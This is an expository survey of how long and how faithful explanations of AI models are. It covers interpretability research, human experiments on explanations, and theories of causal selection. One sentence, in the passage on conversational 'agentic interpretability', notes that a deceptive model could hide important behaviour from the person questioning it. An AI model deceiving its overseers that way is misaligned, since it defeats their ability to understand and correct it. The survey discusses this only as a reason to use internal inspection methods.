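Suzuki and Wang conclude that a model that performs well in a complex environment cannot have an explanation that is both readable and completely faithful. They would give up complete faithfulness in most applications, explain only the parts of a model's behaviour that matter for the purpose, and design AI governance on the assumption that explanations are always incomplete.

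### How much the limit covers

The theorem sets only a low minimum length for explanations of short outputs. A program can always print y by containing a copy of it, so C(y|x) is never much greater than the length of y. The lender's output is a single bit, so the theorem sets no useful minimum length for a faithful explanation of one refusal. For a 1,000-word answer from a language model, it could require at most about 1,000 words of explanation, which takes about four minutes to read. This is hard to reconcile with the conclusion that faithful explanations must be unreadable, at least for one input at a time.

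Suzuki and Wang extend the result to a model's whole behaviour by observing that an explanation of the model must be at least as long, up to a constant, as the explanation for any single input. This adds little by itself, because the length of the longest output still caps this lower limit. The same theorem gives a much stronger limit if a long list of inputs is treated as one input and the list of answers as one output.

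Suppose a lender used 30 two-valued features instead of six, and tossed a coin once for each kind of applicant and recorded the result as its decision. There would be 2³⁰ kinds of applicant, so a faithful explanation of the rule would need about a billion bits, one for each yes-or-no decision, and would take more than three months to read without stopping. The original lender's rule covers 64 kinds of applicant in six lines because its decisions follow a pattern.

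No program can compute Kolmogorov complexity in general, so nobody can calculate whether human language is more like the coin-toss table or the six lines. Suzuki and Wang hypothesize that language is complex, because programs couldn't write good text until large language models arrived. The hypothesis seems reasonable, but we can't use it to work out how much shorter than 56 billion bits an explanation could be.

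Suzuki and Wang leave approximate explanations to future work, but their theorem already restricts some of them. Suppose a short text gave slightly different probabilities from the model's and predicted the correct outputs equally well. Those probabilities would be a good model with a short, completely faithful explanation, which the theorem rules out when outputs are complex. An approximation can therefore be shorter only if it predicts worse. This limit doesn't apply to a letter that cites only missed payments, because the letter doesn't give the probability of every output.

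Faithfulness in this sense concerns outputs, while the breadth and depth of an explanation concern causes. A list of the 64 decisions would be completely faithful to the lender's model without naming any cause. Suzuki and Wang note that one can append the model's internal states to its output, and the same argument then applies to explanations of those states.

Suzuki and Wang treat shortness as necessary for a readable explanation but don't claim that it is sufficient. Kolmogorov complexity ignores running time, so a short explanation could still be useless to a person if getting an answer from it took billions of steps. They list this among the limitations of their work. They also consider the objection that a long text can be easy to read if it is repetitive. They reply that a repetitive text always has a short equivalent, which the theorem rules out too.

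### Circuits for a single task

Researchers who look inside language models usually try to find out how a model performs one task rather than explain the whole model. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) studies GPT-2 small, a 2019 language model with about 124 million weights. Reading the trace of its computation for one token would take about two years.

The task was to complete sentences that name two people and then repeat the name of the one giving something to the other. For example, "When Mary and John went shopping, John gave a drink to" should end with "Mary". Across 100,000 such sentences, the model assigned a higher probability to the right name than to the wrong one 99.3% of the time. Wang and colleagues looked for the circuit behind this behaviour, concentrating on attention heads, the components that move information from one position in the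 text to another. GPT-2 small has 144 of them, in 12 layers.

The circuit contains 26 heads and uses 1.1% of all pairs of a head and a position in the sentence. It finds the names, removes any name that occurs twice, and outputs the one that remains. "Duplicate token" heads signal that John has appeared before. "S-inhibition" heads make later heads attend less to John. "Name mover" heads then attend to Mary and copy that name to the output.

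To test what a circuit can do by itself, Wang and colleagues knock out all the other heads by replacing each one's activation with its average over similar sentences that contain three unrelated names. The average preserves the fact that a name stands in a certain position, but not which name it is. Setting the activations to zero instead gave noisy results. As with the masked pixels in ReX, what a circuit seems able to do depends on what replaces the omitted parts.

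A circuit is faithful if it performs the task as well as the whole model, minimal if it contains no irrelevant parts, and complete if it contains every part that the model uses for the task. Faithfulness is easier to achieve than completeness. For example, GPT-2 small has "backup name mover" heads that normally don't move the name to the output but do so if the regular name movers are removed. A circuit can be faithful without the backups because the regular name movers already move the name.

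The test for completeness is therefore to remove the same heads from the circuit and the whole model and compare the results. If C is the circuit, M is the whole model and K is any set of heads in C, then C without K should perform about as well as M without K. When K is the regular name movers, the whole model still has its backup name movers, so a circuit that lacks those backups performs worse.

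The backup heads count as causes under the broad definition because they change the output when the regular name movers are absent. The Halpern–Pearl definition should give a narrower answer for a single sentence, because it lets us hold the backups at their actual, idle values, and the output then depends only on the regular name movers. The backups are therefore needed in a complete account of the model's ability to do the task, but arguably not in an account of why it output "Mary" this time.

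Other attention heads lower the probability of the right answer. Wang and colleagues speculate that these "negative name movers" make the model's predictions less confident, which reduces the loss from its mistakes during training.

The circuit did much better on the tests than a simpler circuit that was also faithful, but it failed the hardest tests. It also leaves out a large part of the computation. The model's attention layers alternate with multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), which process the information at each position, and Wang and colleagues left all the MLPs in place. Knocking out any single MLP except the first did little harm, but knocking out all the MLPs after the first destroyed the model's ability to do the task. The model therefore uses 26 attention heads, and an unknown contribution from the MLPs, to choose between two names.

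A circuit found on one kind of sentence may not describe how the model handles another. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) reports automated searches for circuits on variants of the same task, with each circuit keeping 5% of GPT-2's connections. A circuit found on sentences with two people scored 0.07 for faithfulness on those sentences, −0.41 on a variant with filler and −0.62 on sentences with three people. But a circuit found on the three-person sentences scored even lower on them, at −0.85, so part of the drop probably comes from the search method or the small size of the circuits rather than from differences in how the model handles the variants.

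### Attribution graphs

Attention heads are large components that do many unrelated jobs, and single neurons often respond to many unrelated concepts. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the AI company Anthropic, uses smaller and more specific units called features. These features belong to a substitute for the model's MLPs, trained so that only a few are active at a time. Many correspond to concepts that people recognise. The substitutes had up to 10 million features for a small 18-layer model and up to 30 million for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model.

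When the researchers replaced the 18-layer model's MLPs with their largest substitute, the most likely next token matched the original model's on about half of the test prompts. They therefore add corrections for each prompt they study so that the output matches exactly. An attribution graph then shows which features were active on that prompt and how much each contributed to later features and to the output. The corrections appear in the graph as error nodes with no inputs, so the graph shows that they had an effect but not where they came from.

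Even a short prompt can produce a graph with millions of connections. Ameisen and colleagues prune it by keeping the nodes and connections that influence the output most. Pruning typically leaves a tenth of the nodes, which explain 20% less of the model's behaviour. The pruned graph often still has hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of connections. If each connection took five words to describe, 20,000 of them would take seven hours to read. That is far less than the two years needed for the unpruned graph, but still long for an explanation of one token.

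The published diagrams are much simpler, because they combine similar features into boxes. In one example, the model completes the prompt "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG". The diagram has three main paths, from "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group". Each passes through features for producing the first letter of that word and then through a feature for producing "DAG". A reader can follow the diagram in a minute because the researchers and their software selected what to include over several rounds.

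"National" has hardly any influence in the graph, although the model needs to take account of the N that is already there. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that the word acts mainly by changing the attention patterns, which determine where information moves from. Their method holds these patterns fixed and doesn't explain them, so the graph leaves out any influence that works by changing them. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) later added explanations of attention patterns, which makes the graphs more complete and presumably larger.

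An exact match between outputs doesn't guarantee that the substitute works the same way as the original model. To check, Ameisen and colleagues strengthened or weakened features and compared the effects with the graph's predictions. The effects generally matched, with some deviations. In a companion paper on Claude 3.5 Haiku, Anthropic's researchers reported that the graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025), which announced the software's public release, described the graphs as "(partially)" revealing the steps a model took.

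### Models with fewer connections

Changing the model can also shorten explanations. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), researchers at OpenAI trained language models while forcing most of the weights to be zero, so that each part of the model had few connections to the rest. They then searched for the smallest circuits that could perform simple tasks. These circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in dense models with similar pretraining loss. Removing a circuit's nodes while leaving the rest of the model intact severely damaged performance, so the circuits were necessary for the tasks as well as sufficient.

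The researchers could make a circuit as accurate as they liked by including more connections. A more complete explanation of a sparse model is therefore still longer, though the trade-off is better than in a dense model. The comparison also covers only simple tasks. An explanation of a whole sparse model might not be 16 times shorter, because a model does a huge number of tasks and its circuits may overlap.

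*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) investigates whether single weights have a meaning that a person could state. This is a harder test because the same weight can belong to many circuits and contribute differently to each. The researchers studied a sparse model trained on computer code, a sparse and a dense model trained on simple stories, and Pythia-70m, an ordinary dense model. A substantial fraction of the non-zero weights in the sparse models had individual explanations, far more than in the dense models. The paper also concludes that a large fraction of all the weights have explanations, partly because it counts the zeros as trivially interpretable. The finding about the non-zero weights is more informative because a zero weight does nothing.

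### What length shows

Philosophers and computer scientists disagree about whether an explanation fails if it is very long. Erasmus, Brunet and Fisher (2021) hold that complexity makes a model's explanation harder to understand but doesn't make the model unexplainable. By their standard, the 112-year trace explains the token. Gilpin and co-authors (2018) hold that a more complete explanation is usually less interpretable.

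These positions are largely compatible. A trace can contain all the information about how a model produced a token even if nobody can learn it by reading the trace, just as Railton's ideal text can exist even if nobody has written it out. It is harder to tell whether length is the only obstacle. If it were, a reader could look up one line of a long explanation and learn something from that line alone.

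Zerilli (2022), in *Explaining Machine Learning Decisions*, distinguishes between fathomable, intelligible and tractable models. A model is fathomable if a person can take it all in at once and work through each calculation in a reasonable time. It is intelligible if a person can inspect it, even if only a piece at a time. It is merely tractable if it consists of well-defined computations that nobody can meaningfully relate to its decisions. Simple linear regression has all three properties, long lists of rules are intelligible and tractable, and deep neural networks are only tractable.

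If the lender's table had 6,000 lines instead of six, nobody could keep it all in mind, but an applicant could still look up her income and see exactly how many points a higher one would add. Each line makes sense on its own because the score is a sum. In a dense neural network, the effect of one weight depends on a vast number of others, so a reader learns almost nothing from looking up one weight. Zerilli quotes the neuroscientist David Marr on processes "whose interaction is its own simplest description". A model like that would have no explanation much shorter than itself.

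Erasmus, Brunet and Fisher seem right about the 6,000-line table, but less clearly right about dense networks. A reader with unlimited time could finish tracing a dense network and still not know what any part of the trace was for. The results on individual weights suggest that this difficulty varies in degree and depends partly on how developers train a model.

Zerilli thinks a full explanation is often unnecessary. Many critics accept that a simple explanation is useful but want a fuller and more faithful one to back it up. He replies that we rarely ask this of people. If we hear that a judge gave a lenient sentence because she wanted to rehabilitate the offender and believed he was remorseful, we assess the sentence on that basis, without any record of what happened in her brain.

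His argument uses the philosopher Daniel Dennett's account of three ways to predict what something will do: apply the laws of physics, consider what it is designed to do, or treat it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires. Predicting a chess computer's moves from physics would be far too laborious. But someone who assumes that the computer "wants" to win and "knows" the rules can rank the legal moves and expect it to play one of the best few.

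Zerilli argues that an explanation is often good enough for judging whether a decision was justified if it has roughly this structure and lets people track how the system behaves. The tracking condition prevents an explainer from making up a plausible story, since anyone with access to the model can test the story on new cases. But two explanations can agree on every case anyone has tried and differ on a rare one, and only a fuller account of the computation could show in advance which is right. Zerilli accepts that some situations require deeper explanations.

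Another way to cope with length is to explain the model through conversation. Kim, Hewitt and colleagues (2025), in *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability*, propose that a language model should explain itself over several exchanges, keeping track of what the listener already knows. Each listener would get the parts they needed without having to read a complete explanation. They admit that this may sacrifice completeness, and that a deceptive model could hide important behaviour from the person questioning it. For high-stakes safety work they recommend methods that examine the model's internals, such as the search for circuits, which aims to be exhaustive.

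## What people do with long and short explanations

Nobody could read the full trace of a language model's computation, but a refused applicant could read all six lines of the lender's table in under a minute. Whether six lines serve her better than one depends on what the explanation is for. She might like the longer explanation more, or feel that she understands the refusal better. She might also get better at predicting the lender's decisions about other people, or at noticing the lender's mistakes. Researchers have run experiments on all four of these effects, and an explanation that does well on one can do badly on another.

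### Liking an explanation

Zemla and co-authors (2017) took 24 explanations from "Explain Like I'm Five", a section of Reddit where people ask for simple answers to hard questions. There were three explanations for each of eight questions about history, public health, law and social policy. Each of 235 people read one explanation and rated its quality on a seven-point scale. The researchers also drew a causal diagram of each explanation and counted its root causes, the ones the explanation didn't trace back to anything earlier.

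Answers with more root causes got better ratings (a correlation of 0.64), and so did longer answers (0.60). The average number of steps from a root cause to the outcome was almost unrelated to ratings (0.08). These readers apparently valued breadth but not depth, though the sample was only 24 answers. People who know more causes may also write better. When the researchers controlled for how articulate an answer seemed, its length no longer predicted its rating.

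A second experiment dealt with this problem. For each of six questions, the researchers prepared two explanations with entirely different mechanisms and a third that joined the two. Of the 90 participants, 75 rated the joined explanations higher on average. The joined version was rated above the average of its two halves for all six questions, but clearly above the better half for only three. It often contained more mechanisms than people had said a good answer should have, but they didn't mark it down.

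Zemla and co-authors suggest that people want enough causes to make the outcome seem inevitable. In the lender's case, adding low income to missed payments raises the probability of refusal from 66% to 94%, so this account predicts that readers would prefer the longer letter. It also predicts that they would not welcome the line about years at address, which makes refusal less probable. The experiment didn't test this second prediction, because both halves of each joined explanation supported the outcome. High ratings also don't show that an explanation is true. One explanation of China's population growth under the one-child policy cited a falling death rate, although the death rate had risen slightly. The researchers suspect that readers assumed the causes they read about were true.

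People also prefer more causes in explanations of a machine's behaviour. Gyevnar, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *People Attribute Purpose to Autonomous Vehicles When Explaining Their Behavior*, showed 54 people short animations of driving and asked them to explain one car's actions. Another 382 people rated 986 of these explanations. The raters preferred longer explanations and those that mentioned more causes, but mentioning the car's goals mattered more than either. Explanations of how the car could have acted differently were the longest, at about 25 words on average, and got the lowest ratings. Length may partly reflect effort, since someone who writes "it just followed the directions" probably hasn't thought hard. The raters saw only the animation, so they couldn't check any explanation against a computation.

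Ahn, Lin and colleagues (2025) made the most direct comparison of complete and selective explanations in *Human-centered explanation does not fit all*. In 2022 they asked 698 US adults to imagine receiving a decision from an AI system. Each person read about one of six situations: a refused loan, a good or bad medical diagnosis, a good or bad film recommendation, or a driving app's warning of a late arrival. Each then ranked six explanations of the decision. One listed all the causes, including those in the person's favour. Another, the counterfactual explanation, described what would have changed the outcome. The other four compared the person with someone else or with their own past.

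Across all the situations, the complete explanation came first for overall preference, detail, understandability, usefulness and trust. Length alone can't account for this, because an explanation that described the full case of a similar person who got the same decision came second to last for usefulness and trust. Some participants wrote that they disliked any comparison with other people.

The complete explanation was less popular for the refused loan than in the other cases. People preferred either the counterfactual ("You could have been granted a loan if you had been employed...") or a contrast with a successful customer. Ahn and colleagues think that these explanations suit situations where one either wins or loses. The written comments suggest another reason. Many people were already sure that only employment or income mattered, and one wrote that no other reason did. A short explanation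 that named the expected cause would satisfy them whether or not it was faithful to the model. None of the participants had really been refused the loan, so a real applicant might want more explanation.

### Feeling that one understands

Participants in the same experiment ranked the six explanations by how well they helped them understand the decision and by how easy it was to pick out the important information. The complete explanation ranked first for understanding but did worse than four of the other five on ease. The counterfactual, which was the shortest, did relatively well on ease but ranked second to last for understanding. So people found the complete explanation harder to use, but most thought it was worth the effort.

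These are judgements about understanding, and people are often wrong about how well they understand something. They may not even distinguish feeling that they understand an explanation from liking it. Gyevnar and colleagues asked separately whether each explanation was satisfying, complete and sufficiently detailed. The answers correlated so strongly (above 0.8) that the researchers averaged them into a single measure of quality.

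Korman and Khemlani, in *How people detect incomplete explanations*, asked what makes an explanation feel complete. Participants imagined they were teachers grading students' explanations of unfamiliar events. In one event, releasing a valve caused an invented factory device called a Zindo to engage a pump, and engaging the pump caused it to narrow an aperture. Because the device was imaginary, people could judge only the structure of the explanation. They rated its completeness from 1 to 5. The table gives the average ratings, with invented examples about lending.

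| Structure | Example | Experiment 1 (51 people) | Experiment 2 (50 people) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-link chain | Losing her job caused missed payments, and missed payments caused the refusal | 3.56 | 3.26 |
| Two causes of one effect | Missed payments caused the refusal, and low income caused the refusal | 3.02 | 2.83 |
| One cause of two effects | Missed payments caused the refusal, and missed payments caused a lower credit limit | 2.84 | 2.64 |
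| Single link | Missed payments caused the refusal | 2.71 | Not tested |

Korman and Khemlani explain the result by how people imagine causes. On their account, someone who hears that A causes B usually pictures a single possibility in which A happens and then B. When B also causes C, the listener can extend the same picture. Two separate causes of C require two pictures, and people find it harder to keep both in mind. An explanation feels complete when it fits into one picture. The low ratings for explanations with one cause and two effects also have a simpler reason, which is that half of each explanation was about something nobody had asked.

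The chain's advantage over two separate causes doesn't necessarily conflict with the results from Reddit, where extra causes helped and extra steps didn't, because the studies made different comparisons. Zemla and co-authors compared two mechanisms with one, while Korman and Khemlani compared two causes with a chain of the same length. In Korman and Khemlani's first experiment, two causes did get a higher rating than a single link, though the difference may be due to chance. The studies also asked different questions, with Zemla and co-authors asking about quality and Korman and Khemlani about completeness. The two are related, since Zemla and co-authors found that people gave lower ratings to explanations in which they saw gaps (a correlation of −0.65), but Korman and Khemlani point out that an explanation could be complete and still bad.

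People can locate some of the gaps as well. *Explanatory Completeness* describes three experiments in which participants read causal chains, some with a link missing, and chose questions to ask about them. Participants detected the missing links, but many also asked about the first event, even when nothing was missing. An unbroken chain can therefore still seem incomplete at its beginning.

The findings suggest that readers are better at noticing a missing link than a missing cause. The story that an applicant lost her job, missed payments and was therefore refused a loan has no obvious gaps. A reader can't tell from it that her income and card utilisation also counted against her, or that the lender's model contains no information about her job. The feeling that an explanation is complete is therefore poor evidence that it leaves nothing out. The full table, which lists six separate causes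 connected only by being added together, might well feel less complete than this story, although the experiments tested no more than two causes.

### Predicting the model

To measure understanding more directly, researchers ask people what the model would do. In *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation*, Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019) wrote lists of rules that recommended foods or medicines for imaginary aliens, so that nobody could rely on prior knowledge. Participants chose a recommendation that followed from the rules, checked someone else's recommendation, or said whether a recommendation would still be right if the alien's circumstances changed. The researchers varied the number and length of the lines in each list, the number of newly defined concepts and how often terms recurred.

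New concepts slowed people by about 20 seconds, and greater length slowed them by about 10 seconds. Repeated terms had less effect. The pattern was similar for foods and medicines and for all three tasks. An earlier account of this research, *How do Humans Understand Explanations from Machine Learning Systems?* (2018), found that length affected accuracy much less than speed. Defining a concept once and then referring to it by name makes an explanation shorter, but people took 12 to 15 seconds longer to use it than one that spelled out the definition each time.

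People also rated longer lists of rules slightly worse, whereas readers of everyday explanations preferred longer ones. This is likely because people had to use the aliens' rules to answer questions, and every extra line gave them more to search through. A reader on Reddit can enjoy an explanation without having to apply it.

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports four experiments in which a total of 3,800 people estimated the prices of New York apartments with the help of a simple linear model. One version of the model used only the number of bathrooms and the floor area, adding $350,000 per bathroom and $1,000 per square foot. The other used these and six more features. Some participants saw the model's coefficient for each feature, and others saw only its inputs and prediction. The two versions gave the same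 rounded predictions for all but one of the apartments, so only the presentation differed.

In the first experiment, about 1,000 people used one of the models and 252 had no model. After ten practice apartments, those with a model guessed what it would predict for each new apartment before seeing its prediction. People who could see the inside of the two-feature model made the smallest errors by a clear margin. A second experiment with 750 people and lower prices gave the same result. In both experiments, people who saw all eight numbers did worst, worse even than those who saw no numbers. The researchers hadn't planned this last comparison, so it deserves less confidence than the finding about the two-feature model.

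The small model's advantage is strong evidence that a few terms are easier to work with than many, but it is not evidence for selective explanations. People who saw two numbers had a complete explanation of a two-feature model, and those who saw eight had a complete explanation of a larger one. Nobody had to predict the larger model's output from only two of its eight numbers. The results with the aliens have the same limitation, because a shorter list of rules described a simpler alien.

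Whether a selective explanation helps people predict a model's decisions depends on how much the omitted causes matter compared with the mistakes people make when they have to handle every cause. Suppose a reader knows only how the lender in the example treats missed payments. She predicts refusal for everyone with missed payments and approval for everyone without, and she is right about 87.5% of applicants. Always predicting approval would make her right about 78%. If she also knows how the lender treats income, her best predictions are right 91% of the time, and with utilisation as well, 95%. All six lines of the explanation allow perfect prediction, but only if she does the sum correctly. If she would get more than one applicant in eight wrong, she would do better with the line on missed payments alone.

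In *Too Much, Too Little, or Just Right?*, Kulesza, Stumpf and colleagues (2013) left parts out of explanations of the same system, a music recommender. The recommender first found listeners with similar tastes, then used 100 decision trees to choose songs by those listeners' favourite artists. Seventeen people without a background in computer science each listened to up to eight recommended songs, read explanations on paper, and said why they thought the system had chosen each song.

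The researchers varied the completeness and soundness of the explanations. Completeness was how much of the system an explanation covered. The most complete explanations showed all 15 similar listeners instead of five, and added the system's confidence and an outline of the whole process. Soundness, which corresponds to faithfulness, was how truthful an explanation was about what it covered. The soundest explanations showed some of the real decision trees, and the least sound replaced them with a rule about a single feature. Participants received a score from 0 to 10, based on how many correct and incorrect things they said about the system.

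Kulesza and colleagues expected medium soundness and completeness to work best, because the fullest explanations might overwhelm people. Instead, people with the fullest and soundest explanations got three of the top four scores, and only they correctly described how the system selected songs. Most people with the medium explanations scored near the bottom. The researchers conclude that completeness matters more than soundness, though very unsound explanations made people work harder and lose trust. But another group, whose explanations were just as complete but much less sound, did not do nearly as well, so completeness may help only when the explanation is also sound. With 17 people in four groups, one or two unusual participants could have changed these results.

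These results are fairly easy to reconcile with the apartment experiments, because the explanations and the tests differed. The fuller explanations of the recommender added different kinds of information, such as how its two stages fitted together, and participants had to describe the system in words. The eight-feature model added more numbers of the same kind, and participants had to calculate. For the lender, one sentence saying that the score is a sum and that the applicant needs more than 0 would probably help a reader more than the last three lines of the table. Neither of the 2025 experiments asked people to predict a model's output, so they don't change these conclusions.

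### Noticing mistakes

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues ended their first two experiments with a one-bedroom, three-bathroom apartment to find out who would correct the price model. The model gave too much weight to bathrooms, which added $1,050,000 to its estimate and made it far too high. People who could see "$350,000 per bathroom" on the screen stayed closer to this estimate than people who couldn't see inside the model. On this task, then, a complete explanation did worse than none. The number of features had no strong effect, so there is no sign that a longer explanation did worse than a shorter one.

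The next two experiments tested possible reasons for this. In the third, 1,000 people estimated every price for themselves before they learned that there was a model, and the disadvantage disappeared. In the fourth, 800 people used the two-feature model, and half of them saw a warning that the apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. Without the warning, people who saw the model's numbers again corrected it less. With the warning, both groups improved, and those who saw the numbers did about as well as the others. The numbers had apparently drawn attention away from the apartment. A one-line warning about the input helped people catch this mistake more than a full account of the computation did.

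People's confidence in a model was again a poor guide to how closely they followed it. In the first experiment, those who saw inside the two-feature model said they were slightly more confident in their model's predictions than those who saw the eight-feature model as a black box. But they followed those predictions no more closely for ordinary apartments, where doing so would have improved their accuracy. In the second experiment, the difference in confidence was too small to detect.

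Experts might benefit from longer explanations for a similar purpose. Lage and colleagues report that Bussone and co-authors (2015) studied systems that help clinicians make decisions. Very detailed explanations increased trust but also led people to rely on the system too much, while short or absent explanations prevented this but reduced trust. On the other hand, Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues found the three-bathroom apartment by looking at their own model's numbers and working out where it would fail, which they say would have been much harder with a black box. A complete explanation seems to help people look for a model's weaknesses in advance, with plenty of time, but to hinder them in spotting one bad estimate in a series of twelve.

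Selective explanations could cause mistakes of their own. Xuan, Sokol and colleagues warn in *Leveraging Complementary AI Explanations to Mitigate Misunderstanding in XAI* that readers may infer false information that an explanation never states. For example, an applicant whose letter mentions only missed payments might conclude that her income was fine. They propose pairing explanations so that one corrects the likely misreading of another. Ahn and colleagues describe a more encouraging experiment, in which people relied less on an automated system when they could help decide what its explanations included. Nobody in these studies showed people two of the eight numbers, told them which six were missing, and tested whether they noticed the extra bathrooms.

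## How explainers choose which causes to name

People who explain everyday events leave out most of the causes, and different people tend to name the same one or two. Readers who know this pattern can infer something about the causes left out, so a short explanation can tell them more than it states. Whether this helps with statistical models depends on what the pattern is and whether the software that writes the explanations follows it.

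### What people tend to name

Psychologists use the term "causal selection" for choosing among known causes. Quillien and Lucas (2023), in *Counterfactuals and the logic of causal selection*, distinguish it from finding out what the causes are. Someone could know everything about how lightning and oxygen combine to start a forest fire and still have no view about which was "the" cause, but in practice people say it was the lightning.

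The best-documented pattern is that people prefer to name abnormal events as causes. An event can be abnormal because it is rare, like lightning, or because it breaks a rule. Woodward's *What Explains Causal Selection?* describes a well-known example of rule-breaking. Staff may take pens from a secretary's desk, but faculty members may not. A staff member and a faculty member each take a pen, and the secretary then can't write down an important message. People rate the faculty member as more of a cause of the problem, although both contributed. Omissions follow a similar pattern. If plants die because nobody watered them, people name the gardener whose job it was rather than the Queen, who also didn't water them.

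The preference reverses when either cause alone would have been enough, and people tend to name the more normal one. This pattern is usually called "abnormal deflation", and the pattern for outcomes that need both causes is usually called "abnormal inflation".

People also favour voluntary actions, especially in causal chains. *Selecting explanations from causal chains* (Hilton, McClure and Sutton, 2010) found that people preferred the link nearest the outcome when a chain consisted of physical events, but traced the outcome back to the distant cause when that cause was a human action. If the wind knocks over a lamp and the lamp starts a fire, people will probably cite the lamp, but if an arsonist pushes it, they will cite the arsonist. People also tended to judge a human action more sufficient for the outcome, which partly accounted for the preference.

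The lender's computation contains no voluntary actions, but a person chose its threshold. Because people usually look for a voluntary action when they explain an event, a reader might trace a refusal past the score to whoever decided that applicants need more than 0 points, though few refusal letters mention that decision.

### Whether the choice has an objective basis

Mill thought there was no scientific ground for calling one condition the cause and the others mere conditions, and he described the way people choose as capricious. David Lewis took a similar view in 1973. He wanted a theory that treats all causes alike, and dismissed the usual way of singling one out as "invidious discrimination".

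Woodward replies that selection is too regular to be capricious. He thinks it serves goals, such as finding the best place to intervene. Our goals depend on us, but which cause best serves a given goal can be a matter of fact. People sometimes select the wrong cause by the standard of their own goals, which wouldn't make sense if selection were only a matter of taste.

Laura Franklin-Hall (2015), in *Explaining Causal Selection with Explanatory Causal Economy*, looks in the causes themselves for a basis for choosing among them. Under her principle of causal economy, a good explanation specifies few details, yet the causes it names would still have produced the outcome if the surroundings had been somewhat different. An explanation of a fire omits oxygen because nearly all similar situations contain it, so mentioning it would add a detail but hardly extend the range of surroundings in which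 the named causes produce a fire.

To illustrate the trade-off, suppose that plants grow if and only if they get both water and fertiliser, and that 90% of gardens get water and 10% get fertiliser, independently of each other. Plants then grow in 90% of the gardens that get fertiliser but in only 10% of those that get water. An explanation that names only fertiliser is therefore almost as good as one that names both, while one that names only water is nearly useless. Naming only fertiliser is close to choosing the smallest set of causes that is sufficient with a probability of 0.9.

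The principle of economy matches people's preferences less well when either water or fertiliser alone is enough for growth. On this simple reading, it gives no reason to prefer one to the other, but people prefer water.

Mill was partly right. The biology of plant growth does not single out fertiliser. If most gardens got fertiliser and few got water, people would name water instead, though the biology would be the same. But how often gardens get water is a fact about gardens, not about the speaker, so the choice looks capricious only if one ignores such frequencies.

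### Two models of the choice

Two mathematical models account for both inflation and deflation. In each, people compare what happened with counterfactuals, which are other ways things could have gone. Suppose a garden got both water and fertiliser, and its plants grew.

Icard, Kominsky and Knobe proposed the necessity-sufficiency model in *Normality and Actual Causal Strength* (2017). A cause C of an outcome E gets the score

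κ(C, E) = P(C absent) × necessity + P(C present) × sufficiency

The necessity of a cause C for an effect E is the probability that E would not have happened if C had been absent and everything else had stayed the same. Its sufficiency is the probability that C would bring about E when the other causes vary as they usually do. The weights on necessity and sufficiency are based on the idea that people imagine normal things more often. A rare cause is usually absent, so people mostly imagine the situation without it, which tests its necessity. A common cause is usually present, so they mostly test its sufficiency.

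If growth needs both water and fertiliser, each has a necessity of 1. Fertiliser has a sufficiency of 0.9, because water is present 90% of the time, so its score is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.99. Water has a sufficiency of 0.1, because fertiliser is present 10% of the time, so its score is 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.19. If either is enough for growth, each has a sufficiency of 1. Each has a necessity of 0 in this garden, because the other was also present. The score of each is then its own probability, 0.9 for water and 0.1 for fertiliser.

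In Quillien and Lucas's counterfactual effect size model, people imagine many alternatives and judge how strongly the cause is associated with the outcome across them. In simple cases like this one, the measure is the correlation between the two. The table shows what happens in 100 gardens that follow the usual frequencies.

| The garden gets | Number of gardens | Growth if it needs both | Growth if either is enough |
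|---|---|---|---|
| Water and fertiliser | 9 | Yes | Yes |
| Only water | 81 | No | Yes |
| Only fertiliser | 1 | No | Yes |
| Neither | 9 | No | No |

If growth needs both, plants grow in nine of the ten gardens with fertiliser and in none of the others, so fertiliser and growth almost always go together. Water is a poor guide, since 81 of the 90 gardens with water have no growth. For events that either happen or don't, the correlation is

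r = [P(C and E) − P(C)P(E)] / √[P(C)(1 − P(C)) · P(E)(1 − P(E))]

If plants need both water and fertiliser, the correlation between fertiliser and growth is (0.09 − 0.1 × 0.09) / √(0.09 × 0.0819), or about 0.94. For water it is about 0.10. If either is enough, the two correlations swap exactly. Plants then grow in all 90 gardens with water and in only one of the ten without it, but they also grow in most gardens without fertiliser.

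These figures don't depend on what happened in the actual garden. Quillien and Lucas think that people imagine alternatives that are both likely and fairly close to the facts. *Unifying inference and selection in singular causal explanation*, by Droop, Quillien and Bramley, uses a version of this idea in which each cause keeps its actual value with a probability of 0.7 and otherwise takes a value drawn from the usual frequencies. The imagined gardens then have water 97% of the time and fertiliser 73% of the time. The next table compares the scores.

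| Measure | Needs both: fertiliser | Needs both: water | Either enough: fertiliser | Either enough: water |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Necessity-sufficiency | 0.99 | 0.19 | 0.10 | 0.90 |
| Correlation, usual frequencies | 0.94 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.94 |
| Correlation, close to the facts | 0.95 | 0.27 | 0.15 | 0.51 |

All three measures score fertiliser higher when growth needs both and water higher when either is enough. The third measure also gives a weaker preference for water than for fertiliser, and experiments with people show the same asymmetry. Quillien and Lucas found that earlier data did not distinguish well between their model and its rivals, so they ran four new experiments, and their model fitted the results best. Woodward thinks the necessity-sufficiency model explains much but not all of the evidence. He describes at least one case in which asking where best to intervene gives a more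 defensible answer.

Quillien and Lucas argue that the purpose of selection is to find causes that will also matter in other situations, which would explain why people imagine so many alternatives. Imagining one cause removed shows whether it made a difference, but this test alone can't distinguish oxygen from lightning, because removing either would have prevented the fire. Also imagining forests without lightning shows that oxygen is usually present without a fire.

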